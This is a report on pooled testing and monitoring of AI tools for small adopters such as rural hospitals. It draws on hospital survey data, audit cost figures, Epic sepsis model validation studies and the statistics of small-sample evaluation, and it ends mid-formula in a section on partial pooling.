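# Shared AI safety infrastructure for small organizations

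## Why small organizations cannot check AI systems alone

Shared AI safety infrastructure is the set of institutions, data, contracts and software that organizations use to test and monitor AI systems together. It includes laboratories that test products for many buyers, registries that gather performance data from many sites, networks in which large hospitals advise small ones, and foundations that maintain free testing tools. It matters most to small adopters, which are organizations that use AI systems made by others and lack the staff to test and oversee them. Typical examples are rural hospitals, community clinics, town governments and volunteer software projects. Most of the evidence comes from US health care, because hospitals there adopted AI quickly and an annual national survey of hospitals includes questions about it.

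Grande Ronde Hospital, a small hospital in La Grande, Oregon, gets its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, from a larger institution. In the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a 2026 round table that Microsoft sponsored, the hospital's medical staff president, Aaron Grigg, said the two institutions have different AI policies. The larger institution sometimes deploys a tool without asking for the hospital's views, and sometimes Grande Ronde needs its approval for a tool the hospital wants. For about a year and a half, the hospital has used an AI note-taker, which listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Grigg worries that doctors rely on it too much, since a doctor who signs a draft unchanged may not have read it closely. He would like to know how much of each draft doctors edit, but someone would have to collect those figures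 and act on them.

The hospital could get a sepsis alert through the same channel. This is a program that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. To find out whether the alert works in La Grande, someone would have to run it on the hospital's past charts and check its warnings against which patients developed sepsis. A small hospital may have had too few sepsis patients for a reliable comparison.

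### The tasks of oversight

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) sets out what hospitals should do about governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, wrote it with the Coalition for Health AI, which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Following this guidance means doing the tasks below, shown with the staff who usually do them in a large hospital.

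- Inventory: keeping a list of every AI tool in use, including those that staff have adopted on their own. The IT department keeps it for an AI committee.
- Vendor review: asking the seller how it tested the tool, on which patients and with what known limits, and agreeing what the seller may do with the hospital's data. Purchasing, legal, compliance and cybersecurity staff share the work.
- Local validation: checking a system's performance on the patients, records or cases of the site that will use it. Data scientists do this with clinicians who specialize in records software.
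- Staff training: teaching users what the tool does and where it fails. Department heads and clinical educators run it.
- Monitoring: measuring performance while the tool is in use, since patients, clinical practice and the software itself all change. The quality department does this with the data scientists.
- Incident response: recording errors and near misses, telling the vendor, and reporting them without names to an outside body that can warn other hospitals. This belongs to the patient safety office.
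- Retirement: switching off a tool that no longer works well enough and moving its users to something else. The AI committee decides together with the department concerned.

Essentia Health, a larger health system based in Duluth, Minnesota, comes close to this pattern. Its chief medical officer, Gratia Pitcher, told the American Hospital Association that a multidisciplinary committee governs AI, the medical informatics office assesses each clinical use, and a separate small group decides whether to proceed. Essentia pilots every tool before wider use because vendors' polished products often perform differently in practice.

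This kind of oversight also depends on different people checking one another. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends the "three lines of defense" that banks use: front-line staff who use a tool, risk managers who monitor it and internal auditors who verify the results. In a hospital where one IT manager chooses the software, monitors it and reports on it to the board, that manager fills all three roles.

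Small hospitals add AI oversight to the structures they already have. Winona Health in Minnesota runs AI through its existing IT governance. At Iowa Specialty Hospital, oversight sits largely with the cybersecurity team, and its chief executive, Amy McDaniel, described the hospital as essentially at square one on policy. *Artificial intelligence in rural health care* (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025), written for the National Rural Health Association, reports that rural providers tend to lack IT staff, legal counsel, research review boards, and large, consistent data. Many of their employees already hold several roles. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI allow for these limits by advising hospitals to use existing structures, check the tools closest to patient care most often, and obtain monitoring from vendors or other outside parties where that helps. Even this approach requires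 someone with the technical knowledge to lead it.

### What the hospital surveys show

The most widely cited measurement of the gap is a study that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota. Of these hospitals, 1,696, or about 65%, used predictive models, MedTech Dive reported. Such models estimate, for example, which inpatients will deteriorate or which outpatients will miss an appointment. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had checked for bias, meaning unequal performance across groups of patients, according to Healthcare Dive. Some later papers wrongly give 2,425 as the number of hospitals that use models.

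Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system checked AI more often. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons the researchers suggested for not checking: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and believing that nobody requires the checks.

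Nong and colleagues found that critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals with at most 25 inpatient beds and a special Medicare status) were less likely to use models. The federal health IT office, ONC, is the better source for checking rates by type of hospital, because it reanalyzed the 2023 answers together with those from 2024. The figures below are the shares of model-using hospitals that had checked all or most of their models on local data.

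| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |

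In 2023, critical access hospitals trailed other hospitals by four points in checking AI for accuracy, a difference small enough to be chance. A year later the gap was fifteen points, because the other hospitals had improved and they had not. The widest gap was between independent hospitals and members of hospital systems, at 35 points in 2024. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, so the group is small and its slight fall from 44% to 41% means little, but the 35-point gap is too large to dismiss. It is also relevant to the case for sharing, because hospital systems already pool this work. For example, Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, is a rural hospital whose parent system has data scientists and clinicians vet AI before, during and after its introduction.

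Newer work covers adoption but not checking. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, studied 2,203 hospitals that answered the survey in 2025. Of these, 81% used AI and 73% used AI note-takers. The share with generative AI inside the records system rose from 32% to 61% in a year, and 77% had generative AI either inside or outside that system. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was not significant. Hospitals with AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16. Among them, critical access hospitals reported about as many uses as the others after adjustment for size, ownership, records vendor and similar factors. A small hospital that adopts AI therefore has nearly as many uses to oversee as a large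 one.

The economist Brian Whitacre and his team found that about half of rural hospitals use AI, compared with more than 80% of urban ones, according to Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026). They also found that hospitals are more likely to adopt AI if they belong to a system or are financially sound. These results are preliminary and rest on the same survey data that Nong and colleagues used, so they do not show what has happened since. Whitacre also pointed out that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program promotes AI without guidelines on how to evaluate it. In *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, Zionts and Tahir (2026) expect the program to bring many new AI tools to rural areas.

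### What self-reported checking cannot show

All of these figures are self-reported. The person who knows most about a hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, answers for the whole institution. Respondents report what share of models the hospital has evaluated for accuracy, bias or performance after launch, "using data from your hospital or health system". Under that wording, a rural hospital in a large system can truthfully count a model as evaluated even if headquarters tested it only on patients in the city. The survey question also sets no minimum for what counts as an evaluation, so "all models" could describe a careful study of a year's charts or an afternoon with the vendor's dashboard. Respondents are not asked what the hospital found or whether it changed anything as a result.

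In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used models said they did not know whether the models had been checked for accuracy, 21% did not know whether they had been checked for bias, and 18% did not know whether they were monitored. Since 82% had checked at least some models for accuracy, only about 3% could have reported checking none. Most of the hospitals that could not report an accuracy check were therefore unsure whether anyone had done one, which is itself a failure of oversight.

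The answers of for-profit hospitals also look odd. In 2023, 85% of them reported checking accuracy and 85% reported checking bias, and in 2024 all three of their figures fell between 81% and 83%. This is probably because a few chains' head offices answered for every hospital they own, though the data cannot confirm this. About half of the hospitals did not respond in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership, region and a few other traits, but weighting cannot correct for differences in diligence between hospitals that responded and those that did not. The survey also leaves out free-standing clinics. Since hospitals have reason to present themselves well, the true rate of careful local checking is probably lower than the reported one.

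### Why approval and vendors' tests do not fill the gap

Small organizations would not need to run their own tests if someone else tested the same tools on similar patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to that role because it reviews medical devices, including some software, before sale. It had authorized more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, but much of what hospitals use is outside its authority. The National Law Review explains that under FDA guidance from January 2026, software is probably not a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to judge. According to the CITI Program, which trains research staff, a time-critical sepsis alarm is still a device. A score that helps a nurse decide which patients to call after discharge may not be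 one.

Authorization is also weak evidence that a system will perform well at a particular site. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI governance in hospitals and found mismatches between approval before sale and performance in use, with little continuous monitoring afterward. Several agencies share responsibility, but none follows a system from approval to retirement.

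Vendors' own tests have the same weakness, because a result holds for the patients who were in the test. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records software. Outside researchers measured its AUROC at 0.63, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the condition higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Rural hospitals have particular reason to expect such gaps because their patients are often older, with more complex illnesses, and are underrepresented in the data that developers train on. Performance can also decline over time, as it did in a study the paper cites that followed four models across 1.83 million records over two and a half years. The decline was most noticeable at one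 year.

Since January 2025, certified records software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) cut back the certification rules, effective around the turn of the year. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the change ends the requirement for these disclosures, known as "model cards". The agency argues that the rules it is removing or revising duplicate others, cover what products already do, or hold back innovation. A large hospital system can still write the same disclosures into its contracts, but a 25-bed hospital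 has little leverage if a vendor refuses to provide them.

Bielick and colleagues argue that if a community hospital cannot afford local validation, one should question whether anyone should deploy AI there at all. They also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing and governments to build public infrastructure for it. A hospital can decline to adopt a new sepsis alert, but abstaining is harder for one like Grande Ronde, whose host can deploy tools on its behalf.

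### The same shortage elsewhere, and ways of sharing the work

Towns and small software projects have the same problem. A town that buys a chatbot for residents' questions, or cameras that read license plates, may have one IT employee or an outside contractor and nobody who can test either product. It often can't find errors afterward either, because no one routinely records that a chatbot gave a resident the wrong tax deadline, whereas a patient's chart eventually shows whether the patient had sepsis. A software project with two or three volunteer maintainers may build on an AI model or accept AI-written code, and it gets only the security testing they have time for, even if thousands of other programs depend on it.

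Small organizations can use pooled evaluation instead of going without AI or using it unchecked. In pooled evaluation, organizations test or monitor systems jointly, or one body does so once for several of them. The aim is often assurance, meaning evidence from someone other than the seller that a system safely does what it should. Existing arrangements differ in which parts of this work they share.

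| Arrangement | What it pools | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratories | Test data, testing staff and reports on products | Hospitals that are considering the same product |
| Joint evaluation across sites | Records, or only the scores that each site computes | Sites with too few cases of their own |
| Monitoring registries | Performance measurements from systems in use | Hospitals and practices with similar tools |
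| Hub-and-spoke networks | The time of experts at well-staffed institutions | Clinics and rural hospitals |
| Shared questionnaires, contracts and certificates | Vendor review and bargaining power | Hospitals, towns and other public buyers |
| Public testbeds and regulatory sandboxes | Test facilities and regulators' supervision | Small developers and early users |
| Open-source foundations | Upkeep of security and testing tools | Small software projects and those who build on them |

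## Which costs of checking AI can be shared

These arrangements all save money because someone does a piece of work once and several organizations use the result. The saving depends on how much of that work each site has to redo for its own patients, software and staff.

### Common work and local work

Suppose twenty rural hospitals are considering the same sepsis alert. They would all ask the vendor the same questions about training data and known limits, and their lawyers would review much the same contract, so they can share this work. They can also share a test design, including which measurements to take and how to code the analysis, and a technical audit of the model's errors on a reference set of patients. Some of this work is beyond any small hospital. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes a Yale Medicine comparison of six systems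 that warn of deteriorating patients. The comparison took a supercomputer several days and found huge differences among the products.

Each hospital still has to do some work itself, such as connecting the alert to its own records, deciding who responds to a warning, and training staff. Patient mix also differs between hospitals, which affects how often a warning is right. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will soon be readmitted. Its AUROC was above the accepted threshold, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. A shared report can give the AUROC, but the proportion of warnings that are false at a particular hospital depends on how common readmission is there.

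Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, similarly separate shared checks from local ones. They propose that a national network of assurance laboratories, and later widely shared software, should check tools against common standards. But they argue that how a tool works within a workflow can only be evaluated where people use it. Common guidelines and open-source software can make these local evaluations cheaper, so hospitals can share the method, but each has to carry out its own check.

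Stanford Health Care's method for assessing AI systems suggests that hospitals can share some parts of this work more easily than others. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment that every AI system proposed there must pass. Staff define the problem, simulate how useful the tool would be, project its finances and review its ethics. Later stages cover technical requirements and a monitoring plan. Only the simulation exists as software that others can run. The rest relies on interviews and custom financial analysis, for which Stanford can share only playbooks and interview guides.

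The simulations also show why a model's benefit differs by site. One model was designed to detect undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Its simulated benefit stopped rising once the specialists who would see the flagged patients had no more appointments. A rural hospital with no such specialist nearby could gain much less from the same model.

### What audits and integration have cost

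The most detailed account of an audit's cost also comes from Stanford. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that estimate a patient's risk of dying within about a year so that clinicians can discuss end-of-life care in time. Because waiting to see who died would have taken too long, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or two years in primary care, and compared the answers with the models' predictions.

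The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting over eight to ten months, with 145 hours in primary care, 88 in inpatient oncology and 111 in hospital medicine. These add up to 344 hours, although Scientific American gives 115 as the total for the two models. All of this was evaluation, since both models were already running. The primary care hours divide as follows, with the last column inferred from the nature of each task.

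| Task in the primary care audit | Hours | Common or local |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how many patients the test needed | 25 | Mostly common |
| Processing and analyzing the data | 41 | Mostly common |
| Extracting the model's predictions | 1 | Local |
| Getting ethics approval to link doctors with their patients | 9 | Local |
| Asking doctors for their judgments | 25 | Local |
| Arranging a gift of chocolates for the doctors | 26 | Local |
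| Doctors' answers, and recording them | 9 | Local |
| Presenting the results | 1 | Local |
| Surveying the decision makers, for research | 8 | Neither |

By this count, 71 hours were local and 66 were common. The doctors needed nine hours to answer, and persuading them to do so took 51 hours. The oncology audit was shorter mainly because two doctors on the research team judged their own patients during their shifts, so nobody had to follow up with them.

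Lu and colleagues attribute 40 of the average 115 hours to rewriting code and drafts, and estimate that repeating the work would take 75. A small hospital that received the finished code would avoid most of the rewriting. It might lose some of that saving if, unlike Stanford, it did not already have its patient data in a standard format and a daily feed of who was in the hospital. Sharing the code would also do little to shorten the eight to ten months the work took, which the team attributes to competing priorities, building relationships and waiting for doctors to reply.

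The most widely circulated figure for the cost of integration is "over $200,000" per model. Ferrum Health's *Explore your AI Deployment Cost*, a sales page for AI governance software, credits it to the journal *NEJM Catalyst* and Stanford. The wording matches a sentence by Callahan and colleagues, who took the figure from work at Duke University. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) reported that Duke spent $217,138 on an application that finds patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. The figure covers both validation and integration, for one application at one academic center almost a decade ago. Sendak and colleagues also estimated that spreading the application to all multihospital systems in the country would cost $38.8 million, because each would repeat the development and validation.

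A newer figure covers evaluation alone. Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe, which turns the recording of a visit into chart entries. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports what the company spent on its own testing. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics, which list what a correct note must contain for each of 823 cases. Computing cost about $25,000, almost all of it to generate and score some 57,000 notes from seven versions of the product. The paper's estimate of $29.50 per clinician-written rubric implies a rate of about $100 an hour, which puts the clinicians' time at about $92,000 and the whole evaluation at about $117,000. Each new version adds roughly $3,600 in computing. These tests are not assurance, because the seller ran them, but an independent laboratory that started from nothing would probably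 spend a similar amount.

At the same rate of $100 an hour, Stanford's audits cost $11,500 on average, about a twentieth of Duke's total. The projects differ too much to subtract one cost from the other, but the gap suggests that Duke spent most of its money connecting the application and fitting it into clinical work. Small sites can share little of that cost.

Support after launch is also hard to divide. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an academic health system that gave Microsoft's AI note-taker to more than 2,400 clinicians. A ten-person team handled installation, training and troubleshooting, or about one support worker for every 240 clinicians. At that ratio, a hospital with 40 clinicians would need only a sixth of a worker's time, but it cannot hire someone who knows all three jobs for so few hours. It also cannot easily build its own oversight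 group. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* estimates that even a small one costs $500,000 in salaries.

Published evaluations often leave these costs out. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a review of 117 economic studies of AI, of which 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. Wang and Wang's own review found that local work, such as correcting drafts and maintaining data, continues long after purchase. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Testing the product before the change could not have caught the drop. Staff found it through routine monitoring, then redesigned the template and retrained users.

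### The cost per member

A simple formula separates these costs:

cost per member = F/n + L + k

Here F is the cost of the common work, n is the number of members that use the same product, L is the cost of each member's local work, and k is each member's cost of coordination, such as meetings, agreements and data formats. An organization that works alone has n = 1 and no coordination cost. The table uses illustrative values of $100,000 for F, $15,000 for L and $2,000 for k.

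| Situation | Share of F | L | k | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organization alone | $100,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $115,000 |
| Two members with the same product | $50,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $67,000 |
| Twenty members, four with the same product | $25,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| Twenty members with the same product | $5,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Any number of members, at best | close to $0 | $15,000 | $2,000 | $17,000 |

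The assumed F is close to the cost of the Hyperscribe evaluation. The assumed L would pay for 150 hours of work at $100 an hour, about twice the local hours in Stanford's primary care audit. The remaining hours would cover some training and data work, but not an integration project on Duke's scale.

Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Adding a second member saves each partner $48,000, while growing from 20 members to 40 saves each only $2,500. Using the same product matters more than the size of the group, since a network of 20 hospitals with five different sepsis alerts pays for five audits. Some of F carries over between products, because the vendor questions and the test design can stay the same. If $40,000 of the $100,000 carried over, all 20 members could split it, and the four with the same product would split the remaining $60,000. Each of those four would then pay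 $34,000 instead of $42,000.

The cost to each member never falls below L + k, here $17,000 per product, however many members join. Hospitals report about nine AI uses on average, so if each were a separate product, the minimum would be $153,000, a large sum for a 25-bed hospital. Small hospitals also have fewer patients over whom to spread the cost. Stanford declined to advance a tool that screens emergency patients for a type of heart attack because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost. Many tools in a small hospital would affect fewer.

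A hospital without money for checks will compare $22,000 with the cost of skipping the check, not with $115,000, and skipping it costs nothing until something goes wrong.

### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Members also have to agree to pay, which can be difficult when they are funding a public good. A public good, such as a test report that a laboratory publishes on its website, is one that people can use without paying and that one person's use does not diminish. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide such goods even when every member would gain, because each does better if the others pay.

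In the example, a hospital that pays its share spends $22,000, while one that waits for the published report gets the same information and spends only $15,000, on its local work. If one hospital withdraws, each of the other 19 pays a share of $5,263 instead of $5,000, so they have little reason to object. But if all 20 hospitals free ride in this way, nobody commissions the test.

Olson saw two solutions to free riding. Organizers can offer a benefit that only payers receive, or a member with enough at stake may pay for everything. A large hospital system might commission the $100,000 test for its own purposes and publish the results, which small hospitals could then use for free. But the test would cover the products that the large system buys and the patients that it treats, who may be younger and healthier than those at the small hospitals.

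Goods that a group can keep from outsiders are now called club goods, after James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A monitoring registry is a club good if only members can read its findings, which gives hospitals a reason to pay for it. Buchanan asked how large a club should be, given that each new member spreads the cost but adds crowding. In a registry, crowding is mostly extra coordination, with more data formats to reconcile and more contracts to sign. Suppose that k is $100 times the number of members instead of a fixed $2,000. Twenty members still pay $22,000 each. The cost per member is lowest, at roughly $21,300, with about 32 members, and reaches $26,000 with 100.

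Excluding clinics that cannot afford the registry's fee also does harm. Letting one more clinic read the findings costs almost nothing, so shutting it out saves the members very little and leaves its patients worse protected. Grants or public money can pay the fee for such clinics.

A registry's own members can also free ride. A hospital may pay the fee and read everyone else's results but never submit its own data. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that the users helped to write, monitoring, and penalties that began small. Irrigation is the closest parallel, because farmers who draw water also have to maintain the canals. A registry like this would let members set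 the reporting rules. It might send a reminder to a hospital that missed a quarterly submission, and withdraw access only if the hospital kept missing submissions.

### Whether automated testing lowers the common or the local cost

AI tools now do part of the testing, and F accounts for most of the savings measured so far. Shah and colleagues had an OpenAI model, o3, write one rubric for each of the 823 cases. The rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for one written by a clinician. Software then used the rubrics to score the 57,000 notes for about $10,000. Clinicians could not have scored them for that price. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade other systems' free text, concludes that these judges save enough time and money to make routine monitoring feasible. It presents them as an addition to clinicians' review, not a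 replacement.

AI judges also need testing. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier comparisons of AI judges with people. The judges agreed closely with people on clinical summaries, but in another study the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. The paper therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a judge can recognize when it lacks the basis for a verdict. These checks take physicians' time, which a small adopter cannot spare, but a laboratory that validates a judge for discharge summaries can offer it to every member. Automation therefore reduces F, but F still includes expert work that small organizations need to share.

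Artificial test cases are another cheap input. Shah and colleagues generated 87 of them for $3, but clinicians asked to tell them from real cases recognized them 86% of the time. Overly polished speech and perfect turn-taking made them recognizable. The team concluded that such cases help cover rare situations but cannot yet fully replace real visits.

The evidence on L mostly concerns chart review, which means reading past records to find out what happened to each patient. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, an AI system extracted the facts and people verified them, which was faster and more accurate than fully manual review. The researchers released their software, so other hospitals can reuse it. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* found acceptable accuracy at a university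 hospital, but also found that the human effort of checking the output was a key barrier to wider use. A hospital that wanted to test a sepsis alert on last year's patients could save many hours this way if a clinician had time to verify the results.

Under the formula, organizations that already share gain more from savings in L than from savings in F. With 20 members on the same product, halving F saves each of them $2,500, while halving L saves each $7,500. For an organization on its own, halving F saves $50,000. Automated testing therefore helps most where few others use the product, as with a town that has an unusual chatbot. If F fell to $10,000, an organization would pay $25,000 to check a product alone and $17,500 as one of 20 members, so sharing the test itself would save much less.

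Further cuts in L would have to come from data connections, training and the daily work of correcting the tool. AI coding agents could probably write much of the code for data connections, though none of these studies measured how much that would save. At Stanford, extracting Epic's predictions took only one hour, but it required an employee with privileged access to the records system.

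## What pooled data adds to a small site's own test

Pooling data makes a test cheaper. It can also supply evidence that a small hospital could not get alone, however much it spent, because it treats too few patients. Another hospital's result is not a substitute, since the same product can perform well in one place and badly in another. Researchers have documented this variation most thoroughly for Epic's sepsis model.

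### How one sepsis model performed at different hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where chance would score 0.5. In an outside test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.63. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation (IHPI), the tool raised an alert on nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

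Epic and Singh's team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff were already recognizing. Singh's team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise, but did not call its analysis wrong.

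Results also differed between hospitals when researchers used one definition throughout. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. The average across all the outside tests they found was 0.65, and chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between sites. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less sick. That is encouraging for a rural hospital, but the smallest of the nine supplied almost 34,000 admissions in two and a half years, far more than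 a 25-bed hospital handles.

In 2022, Epic replaced the model with one that it can tune to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same stays.

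| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC, new version | Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The cut-offs matter most to a hospital that hopes to copy someone else's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because a higher cut-off flags fewer patients. The figures also depend on how researchers count. Michigan's AUROC was 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each stay once, and 0.72 when they counted every score the model produced during a stay.

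All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients before the test, so the study does not show how well it works without tuning. A hospital with few past sepsis cases has little data to tune it with. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### What twenty cases can show

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to test it locally. If a rural hospital treats 20 sepsis patients in a year and its alert catches 14 of them, its measured sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, is 70%. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 48% to 85%, so the alert might miss half of all cases or only one in seven.

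Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest aiming for an interval no more than 10 points wide. The number of cases needed is

cases = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / SE²

where SE, the standard error, is the interval's width divided by 3.92. For a sensitivity of 70% and a width of 10 points, the answer is 323 cases, or 16 years of this hospital's sepsis patients. An interval 20 points wide would still take 81 cases, or four years. Whittle and colleagues also warn that the simplest interval formula is unreliable in small samples. It would give 50% to 90% here, so the figures above use Wilson's method, which behaves better with few cases.

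AUROC is just as hard to estimate precisely. If the hospital's 20 cases were among 1,000 patients and the measured AUROC was 0.80, the standard formula would give an interval of about 0.70 to 0.90. That range includes three of the new model's four results and some of the old Epic model's better ones.

The usual rule of thumb is that a test on new patients needs at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, where an event is a patient who develops the condition. It comes from work such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six published models on samples of different sizes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the spread of its predictions.

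Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. Estimating its AUROC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, of whom 149 deteriorate. Checking its calibration (for example, whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk do deteriorate) requires 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate. To illustrate smaller tests, they simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the rate of deterioration appeared to range from 0 to 30% across the tests.

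A hospital could collect cases for longer, but the product would change in the meantime. A hospital that began counting in 2018 would have had about 80 sepsis cases when Epic released the new version. A hospital can gather past cases from old charts in an afternoon, if it recorded the necessary data the same way throughout.

### What thirty hospitals show about one

Suppose 30 such hospitals combine a year's results, giving 600 sepsis cases. If the alert caught 420 of them, its sensitivity is again 70%, with an interval of about 66% to 74%. This is precise enough to decide whether the product is worth recommending to hospitals of this kind.

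The pooled result describes the average hospital, but each member wants to know how sensitive the alert is at its own site. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points, 95% of them lie between about 54% and 86%. A hospital that knew only the pooled result would be nearly as uncertain about its own alert as one that knew only its own 20 cases. Allowing for this variation also makes the average slightly less certain, with an interval of 65% to 75%.

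The network can use its own results to estimate how much true sensitivity varies between hospitals. If every hospital had the same true sensitivity, chance would still give their results a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105. If the 30 results have a standard deviation of 13 points, their variance is 0.0169. The difference, 0.0064, is the estimated variance of the true values, which gives a standard deviation of 8 points. Hospitals could plausibly differ by more if they all ran the product at the same cut-off, given how far apart the cut-offs were in the study by Wong and colleagues.

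Pooling can also give small members results that mostly reflect a larger member's data. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines a readmission model used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. Adjusting the model's risk estimates to local patients required about 16,500 records at one satellite and 15,300 at the other, but they had only 3,187 and 905. When the researchers combined all three hospitals' records, 88% to 97% came from the main hospital, so the adjusted model behaved almost exactly like one adjusted to the main hospital alone.

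### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard way of using both kinds of evidence. Partial pooling estimates a site's performance from its own data and other sites' data, and weights each by how much it tells:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × pooled result

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

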